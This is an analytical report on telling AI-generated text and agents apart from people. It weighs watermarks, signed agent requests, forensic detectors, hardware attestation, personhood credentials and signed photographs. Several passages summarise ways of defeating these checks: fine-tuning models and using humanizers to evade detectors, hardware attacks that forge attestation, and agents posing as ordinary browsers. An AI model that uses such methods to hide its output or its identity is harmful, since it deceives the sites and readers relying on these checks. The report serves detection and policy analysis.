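| Population | *a* | *b* | *c* | *m_a* | *m_b* | *d* | Escape share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, favourable | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| All tokens, unfavourable | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
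| Text strangers read, favourable | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Text strangers read, unfavourable | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Abusive messages, favourable | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Abusive messages, unfavourable | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.99 |

Closed models produce a larger share of the AI text that strangers read than of all AI-generated tokens, because much of that text presumably comes from people using ordinary chatbot apps. That should help detection, but those people include ChatGPT users outside the EU, whose text is unmarked. People also often shorten or edit what they publish, which can sharply reduce detection.

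The favourable row for abusive messages assumes that abusers choose models much as other people do. The unfavourable row assumes that professionals with local models send most of the messages. No available measurement rules out either assumption.

All six figures are worldwide. If hosts complied fully, the share of ordinary text that escapes within the EU would be much closer to the 0.15 in the hypothetical full-marking case, though text from elsewhere would still reach European readers.

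### How many agents sign their requests

For web requests, the share that escapes is the fraction without a valid signature, and no company seems to publish it. Lumar, which sells website-analysis software, describes signed requests in its *Web Bot Auth directory* as in early production but "still niche on the open web."

One approach is to count products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only ChatGPT's signed its requests. Seven published stable names and IP addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Adoption of signing has grown since, and Lumar lists Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, as signing by default.

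Counting requests gives a different result because a few products generate most of them. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents and crawlers in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Agents that operate a browser for a user made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1 percent of the quarter's monthly average.

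ChatGPT's cloud browser made more of those 58.2 million requests than any other product. Muse, Meta's personal agent, made about 19.5 million, so ChatGPT made between about 19.5 million and 38.7 million, or between a third and two-thirds of the total. If ChatGPT signed every request and no other agent did, the unsigned share of browser-agent requests was also between a third and two-thirds.

That range may already be out of date. Muse became fully available only on 22 September and then made about 2.4 million requests a day. At that pace it would make about 73 million in a full month, more than the whole category made in September. If the other agents' traffic stayed level, ChatGPT's share would fall to between 17 and 35 percent, leaving 65 to 83 percent of requests unsigned unless Muse signs too. Whether Meta signs Muse's requests could therefore change the result more than anything home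 users do.

If the count includes crawlers, and again assuming that only ChatGPT's browser signs its requests, more than 99 percent of requests are unsigned. That figure overstates the problem, because many crawlers give a name that websites can check against published IP addresses, so their unsigned requests aren't anonymous.

DataDome's figures include only the agents it recognises, so they may leave out a home agent that passes for a customer. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that many browsing agents send the same generic browser name as a person's copy of Chrome and that some don't identify themselves. Among agents trying to pass for people, the unsigned share is close to 100 percent by definition.

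The total amount of AI traffic is itself uncertain. Weiss and colleagues at Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also uses Cloudflare's data but puts bots at 35.5 percent of web requests in the third quarter of 2026. DataDome's figure for its customers' sites was 26.5 percent over the year to June. The companies presumably count different kinds of requests on different sites, and all three figures include bots unrelated to language models.

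A shop also cares about some requests much more than others. In a sample of Muse's traffic, about 7 percent of requests went to pages with forms, where an agent could post a review or open an account. The share of all requests that are signed would therefore mostly describe agents reading pages.

### What a missing mark shows

The higher the escape share, the less a missing watermark shows. Let *p* be the fraction of all text in some population that is AI-made. If false positives are rare enough to ignore, the chance that an unmarked text is AI-made is the escaped AI text, *pE*, as a share of all unmarked text:

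*pE* / (*pE* + 1 − *p*)

When half of all text is AI-made, this simplifies to *E* / (1 + *E*). With the invented escape share of 0.51, an unmarked text has a 34 percent chance of being AI-made. If hosts mark all their output and the escape share is 0.15, the chance falls to 13 percent. The table adds two other values of *p* and the highest escape share estimated above for all tokens.

| AI-made share of all text | *E* = 0.15 | *E* = 0.51 | *E* = 0.86 |
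|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 13% | 34% | 46% |
| 90% | 57% | 82% | 89% |

In the bottom row, an unmarked text is more likely than not to be AI-made even if every host marks its output. A forum where bots write most of the posts therefore couldn't treat unmarked posts as human, although a missing mark would still be some evidence that a person wrote the post. In the top row, unmarked text is nearly always human, but mainly because AI text was rare to begin with.

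A reader also has to use the escape share for the population being judged. Suppose that half of a shop's coffee-grinder reviews are AI-made, and that professionals with local models write so many of the AI-made reviews that 96 percent of them carry no mark. An unmarked review then has a 49 percent chance of being AI-made. If the shop used the worldwide escape share of 51 percent instead, it would put the chance at 34 percent and trust unmarked reviews more than it should.

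## What can identify AI or people without the model provider's help?

A shop that learns little from a missing watermark has other options that don't require help from the company that made the model. It can study the writing itself, use hardware attestation to check which model ran, ask for proof that a review comes from a person or a photograph from a camera, or limit who can post and how often.

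Only the first approach, detection, tries to recognise text from a local model when the user wants to hide that a model wrote it. Detectors have become very good at spotting long, unedited English text from models they know, but they can miss most of a new open-weight model's output, and retraining a model for a few dollars can defeat them. Proof that an account belongs to a person is less vulnerable to local models because it doesn't depend on recognising AI. However, that person may still post text that a model wrote.

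### Detectors that need no key

Forensic detectors look for patterns that appear in a model's writing even without a watermark, such as hedged claims or stories with an explicit moral. Some, like the free program Binoculars, measure how predictable the text is to other language models. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing. The newest method is to ask a leading chatbot who wrote the text.

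None of these methods needs a secret key. Training a classifier requires samples of each model's writing, but anyone can download an open-weight model and generate as many samples as they like.

Detectors seem to recognise mainly a chatbot's writing style, rather than machine authorship in general. Developers first train a "base" model to continue all kinds of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of models such as Llama-3.1-8B the same human-written openings and compared continuations of similar length. The detector Pangram flagged nearly all of the assistants' texts as AI-written, but fewer than one in ten of the base models'. Most people presumably prefer the assistants because base models are harder to direct, but a local user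 can often download either.

In recent tests, the best detectors have made few errors. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran several detectors on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written ones. Of 9,687 English documents known to be written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also found few false positives. In that study, Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain no AI writing.

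A shop could run a detector on its own computer. On a smaller sample, Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model that fits on a gaming graphics card, correctly classified 89.5 percent of the fully AI-written documents and 99.6 percent of the fully human ones. Its accuracy fell to 51 percent on documents where the ideas came from a person but a model had written or polished the prose.

Identifying which model wrote a text is harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35 percent of texts from eight other developers. It attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. A shop that detected an AI-written review from one of these models might therefore complain to the wrong company.

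### New models and retrained models

Detectors also need updating for new models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed. They trained their own detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8 percent of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model and the newest of the 23. One trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4 percent, so the model's style was recognisable, but the first detector had not been trained on it.

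Collapses like this were rare. Of the 20 models that had predecessors from the same company, 18 stayed above 85 percent. The two exceptions, Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, had changed most in vocabulary. A detector must also recognize old models, especially open-weight ones, because people can keep using them for years. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites.

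Retraining is a more serious problem because the detector's developer can't usually obtain samples from a private model. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned several models on up to 2,000 real Twitter posts. This took ten minutes to three hours per model and cost 3 cents to $26. On an even mix of human posts and posts by Llama 3 8B, the commercial detector GPTZero was right 91 percent of the time before the fine-tuning and 50 percent afterwards, no better than chance. A detector trained on the fine-tuned model's own posts was still right 80 percent of the time.

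The result is relevant to CopyCop, the Russian network that probably runs an altered version of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning can also erase most of a watermark embedded in the weights, so a campaign that retrains a model to sound more natural may unintentionally defeat both methods.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a similar drop in longer prose. They had ordinary chatbots imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 including generating the excerpts. ChatGPT is a hosted model, but people can fine-tune open-weight models similarly. The researchers think fine-tuning removed clichés and other patterns that had made the chatbots' writing recognizable as AI.

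| Pangram's task | Easier case | Caught | Harder case | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno) | GPT-5 | 94% | Muse-Glimmer | 20% |
| Continued texts (Anand and colleagues) | Assistant models | 98.5% | Base models | 9% |
| Literary excerpts (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Prompted chatbots | 97% | Fine-tuned ChatGPT | 3% |

The rows cover different versions of Pangram. Nakajima and Mizuno tested version 3.3.2, which the company retired on 30 September 2026, so the current version may do better on Muse-Glimmer. Their test was also harder than Desai and colleagues' main test, because the models were rewriting human-written abstracts rather than writing from scratch.

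A user can also run the finished text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to seem less like AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites that had been through a humanizer.

### One percent of a million posts

A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 posts on a site with a million human-written ones. The table shows results for four combinations of error rates, assuming the site also has 50,000 AI-written posts.

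| Detector | Human posts flagged | AI posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives, 97% detection | 10,000 | 48,500 | 17% |
| 0.01% and 97%, like Gemini 4 Carbon | 100 | 48,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.02% and 20%, like Pangram 3.3.2 on Muse-Glimmer | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 11.9% and 98.6%, like 23 detectors used together on Muse-Glimmer | 119,000 | 49,300 | 71% |

The last row shows the results when a site tries to cover every model by running a separate detector for each. Nakajima and Mizuno found that their 23 detectors together flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. Independent errors would have produced 21 percent, but the detectors made some of the same mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's. When the researchers made the 23 detectors stricter, so that together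 they flagged a similarly small share of human abstracts, the detectors still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

The second row is probably too optimistic for an ordinary website. One error in 9,687 documents is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06 percent, or 600 wrongful flags per million documents. The test documents also averaged 751 words, more than twice the length of the coffee-grinder review, and shorter text gives a detector less evidence.

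Detectors also wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh and found that one flagged 81.4 percent of human-written passages. Even good detectors are weaker outside English. Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of the machine-written text in a non-English benchmark, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

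People who write a text themselves and let a model tidy it are at particular risk of being flagged. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on whether the shop wants to detect AI use or deception. A customer who uses a model to correct the grammar of an honest review has used AI but hasn't deceived anyone. Paraphrasing can also get human text flagged. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Binoculars was set to flag 1 percent of human documents, but it flagged 14 percent after a paraphrase.

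The EU's code of practice, from June 2026, makes forensic detection optional. The measure covers text from a company's own system or model after someone has removed the mark, and it lets companies restrict the results to verified experts. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. The November tests weaken the case for that judgement on false accusations, at least for long English text that nobody has edited with AI, but the high miss rates for new and retrained models still support it.

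### Chips that vouch for a model

Hardware attestation lets a user prove which model ran. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can run without interference from the rest of the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that the processor can also prove to someone who can't inspect the machine that the expected program is running there.

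*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends this to a model in roughly four steps:

1. At startup, the protected program computes a hash of the model's weights.
2. It signs the hash with a key held in the protected area. The signature also covers a random number from the person checking, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. For each answer, it signs a statement that ties together the model's hash, the input and the output.
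4. The person checking compares the hash with that of the model they expect.

Open weights make the last step easier, because anyone can download the published file and compute its hash. For a closed model, outsiders must trust the company to report the correct hash. Fine-tuning a model changes its hash, so the check would also reveal an altered version.

Hardware attestation could let agent registries detect when a business quietly replaces the model behind a registered agent, which they can't do now. But the chip has to measure the model itself. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that some systems attest only how the machine started up, which doesn't establish the model's version.

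The method needs cooperation from the user and the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the checker must trust the manufacturer's master keys and firmware, and that it works only on certain graphics chips, not on Google's or Amazon's AI chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found in September 2026 that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google offered attested model runs through their APIs, although the underlying technology was ready. Ansari expected integration to take two or three years, and signed certificates for individual outputs to take five to ten.

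Ansari mentions Nvidia's H100 and B200, which are data-centre chips, so someone at home with a gaming card probably can't take part. The owner of a home machine can also open the case and tamper with the hardware. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and used the captured data to extract secret keys. With those keys, an attacker can make an AI program appear to run under Nvidia's protection when it doesn't.

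Such attacks are inexpensive. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that WireTap, a related attack on older memory, takes under $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes. The researchers who discovered WireTap recommended that networks stop accepting just anyone's machines as trusted members. A signed statement from a machine in a guarded data centre is therefore much better evidence than the same statement from a machine in someone's home.

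Software can sometimes prove, without a special chip, that a particular model produced an answer. A zero-knowledge proof could do this, but *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce the proof as a fast server takes to process the input. That system also proves the result of a simplified model, so an honest operator whose real model gives a slightly different answer can't produce a proof.

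Open-weight models allow a simpler check. A user can share the prompt and the random seed, and the checker can run the same weights again to see whether the answer matches. *FlashProve-Next* dismisses this method for closed models because customers never have everything they would need. A user running a local model does have everything needed, but must let the checker read the prompt.

All of these methods let operators support claims they choose to make. A hospital, for example, could use one to show an inspector that it runs an approved model on its own servers. But if an operator makes no claim, a shop can't distinguish the operator's computer from a customer's laptop. A reviewer also can't use attestation to prove that no AI was involved, because a signed record of one computation doesn't rule out the use of AI on another computer.

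### Proof of a person

The shop could ask for evidence that someone is human instead of looking for AI. A personhood credential is a digital token from an issuer who has checked that the applicant is a real person and hasn't already enrolled. The check might involve an official document, an in-person visit or a biometric scan. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes the aim as guaranteeing one account per person.

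A credential for human users doesn't have to reveal to websites who its holder is. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the cryptography in their scheme for bots overlaps with work already under way on credentials for people. As with the bots, a site would learn only that the credential is valid and whether its holder already has an account there. A scheme for people needs an issuer that websites trust, and users willing to enrol.

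Unmarked models don't defeat this kind of proof, because it doesn't rely on anything the model does. Let *h* be the share of genuine reviews that come with a credential, and *g* the share of AI-written fakes that do. Finding a credential multiplies the odds that a review is genuine by *h*/*g*, which doesn't include the escape share that made missing watermarks so uninformative.

Suppose that half of a shop's reviews are genuine, that 70 percent of genuine reviewers use a credential, and that 10 percent of the fakes carry one. A review with a credential then has an 88 percent chance of being genuine, and a review without one has a 25 percent chance. These figures are the same whether the fakes came from ChatGPT or a model run on a home computer. But if people start lending their credentials and the share of fakes that carry one rises to 35 percent, the chance that a review with a credential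 is genuine falls to 67 percent.

Requiring credentials mainly raises the cost of fake reviews. A home computer can write a thousand short reviews for well under a dollar. But if the shop accepts one review of the coffee grinder per person, a thousand fakes also require a thousand people's credentials, which would cost $2,000 if each could be borrowed for $2.

Some lending of credentials would be honest. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a legal right for account holders to let an automated agent act for them, within the limits of their own account and for as long as they wish. The agent would represent the user rather than become a separate participant. A person with a disability might depend on such an agent. But as the practice becomes more common, a credential shows less about whether a person or an agent is using the account.

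A credential also can't prevent its owner from pasting in text from a local model. It does limit how many reviews one person can post and gives the shop an account to suspend, which may be enough if the shop is worried about large numbers of fake reviews. It wouldn't help a teacher find out whether a student wrote an essay, because the teacher already knows the student is a person.

A credential system would put people without credentials at a disadvantage. They may lack documents, live where no accepted issuer operates, or refuse to give a company a scan of their face. Issuers would also gain considerable power over who can take part in online life, and a mistake by one could lock someone out of many sites at once.

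A credential that hides a person's name may not keep them anonymous. Desai and colleagues found that the models that recognise AI writing can often recognise human authors too. From the text alone, Claude Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and for 69 percent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in a year. People who have published little are much harder to identify. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, could not identify who wrote any of 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it.

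### Proof of a recording

Photographs allow more direct proof, because a camera can sign a picture the moment it takes it, using a key kept in protected hardware. The result is a Content Credential or something similar. Both the camera's manufacturer and the photographer have to cooperate.

An unmarked image generator doesn't defeat this scheme either, because it can't produce the camera's signature. A faker would have to extract the key, trick the camera's software, or point a real camera at a screen showing the generated picture. In the last case the signature would be valid, because the camera did take that photograph. If the camera records distance or focus, that information might reveal the flat screen.

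Signed photographs are therefore most useful where people expect them, for instance from a news agency whose photographers all have cameras that can sign their pictures. A shop can't expect them from its customers, because many will have older cameras and others will crop or brighten the picture in a program that doesn't preserve the signed record.

Nothing comparable exists for writing. A keyboard could sign every keystroke, but the signature would prove only that somebody pressed the keys, and that person might be copying from another screen.

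### Control over downloads

Sites that distribute models could refuse to host any without an embedded watermark, as California will require in some cases for image and audio models. This would mainly affect casual users, who tend to take what a popular site offers. It wouldn't affect copies people already have, and anyone determined to get an unmarked model could find one through another site or person.

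Ansari cites an argument that restricting access to open-weight models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. For home users, governing the hardware would presumably mean graphics cards that block unapproved models. This would cover far more than a rule for download sites, but it would let manufacturers or governments control what people compute in private, which is hard to justify for the sake of labelling product reviews.

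Even the milder rule for download sites has drawbacks. Small developers would have to add a watermark and keep a detector running. Researchers use base models and unusual variants for many legitimate purposes, and people who build forensic detectors need samples from the models that the rule would make harder to find.

The EU code is narrower. Companies that sign it may not offer or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks. This would cover a program that strips watermarks, but probably not an ordinary program for running models, which has other purposes and simply doesn't add a mark.

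### Control over senders

Websites can control what they receive without knowing which model a visitor uses. Rescorla and Barnes describe sites that look for bot-like behaviour, such as many requests, very short gaps between them, or an attempt to retrieve every page. The site can then restrict those visitors unless they authenticate. Ansari found that fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, but controls on the platform can survive it. The same reasoning applies to a local model, because its user can change everything except the website.

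Like rate limits, these controls can stop a flood from a few accounts but not a trickle from many.

Refusing everyone who lacks a credential is much more effective but also much more harmful. It shuts out home agents, including harmless ones, and people who can't or won't enrol. An employee who wants to describe dangerous conditions at work may stay silent if posting requires any contact with an identity checker, even one that promises not to share names. Rescorla and Barnes also warn that a site could learn more about supposedly anonymous visitors by varying which issuers it accepts.

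Small sites would struggle to run their own credential systems, because bot operators wouldn't bother to register with each one. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large company that carries traffic for many sites could run one for them. But that company could refuse to register a hobbyist's self-hosted agent, shutting the agent out of a large part of the web.

Sites can also delay posts from unidentified visitors instead of refusing them, show them less prominently, or ask for proof only when someone posts unusually often. These measures allow anonymous speech but let some fakes through.

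### Choosing between them

The table separates proof that someone is a person from proof that something is a recording, and controls on downloads from controls on senders, because these measures burden different people.

| Approach | What it proves | Who bears the burden | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic detectors | The text resembles AI writing | People wrongly flagged, especially those who edit with AI or write in poorly covered languages | Retrained models, base models, some new models and short posts |
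| Hardware attestation | A particular model produced a particular output, if the chip is sound | Users who choose to make the claim | Any computer that makes no claim |
| Personhood credentials | An enrolled person's credential is behind the account | People who can't or won't enrol | AI text posted under a real or borrowed credential |
| Signed photographs | A recognised camera took the picture | Owners of other cameras | All writing, and photographs of screens |
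| Control over downloads | Nothing about any particular text | Small developers, researchers and hobbyists | Existing copies and other sources |
| Control over senders | Nothing about who wrote the text | Unidentified visitors, human or not | Occasional posts at a human pace |

Suppose the shop has 10,000 genuine reviews and 1,000 fakes, all from local models. If a detector catches 20 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.02 percent of the genuine reviews, it removes 200 fakes and about 2 genuine reviews. If the faker has fine-tuned the model and the detector catches only 3 percent, it removes 30 fakes. If the shop instead requires a personhood credential, and 70 percent of genuine reviews and 10 percent of fakes pass, as before, it removes 900 fakes but also 3,000 genuine reviews. The share of fakes falls from 9 percent to 1.4 percent.

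A shop has a better option than any of these because it knows who bought the coffee grinder. It can list reviews from confirmed buyers first and mark the others as unconfirmed. A faker with a local model would then have to buy a grinder for every convincing review, while a real customer who used AI to tidy the wording would still be listed as a confirmed buyer. People who received the grinder as a gift could still post, but their reviews would appear lower. A political forum has no purchase records, so it faces a harder choice between letting in more fakes and turning away people who need to stay anonymous.
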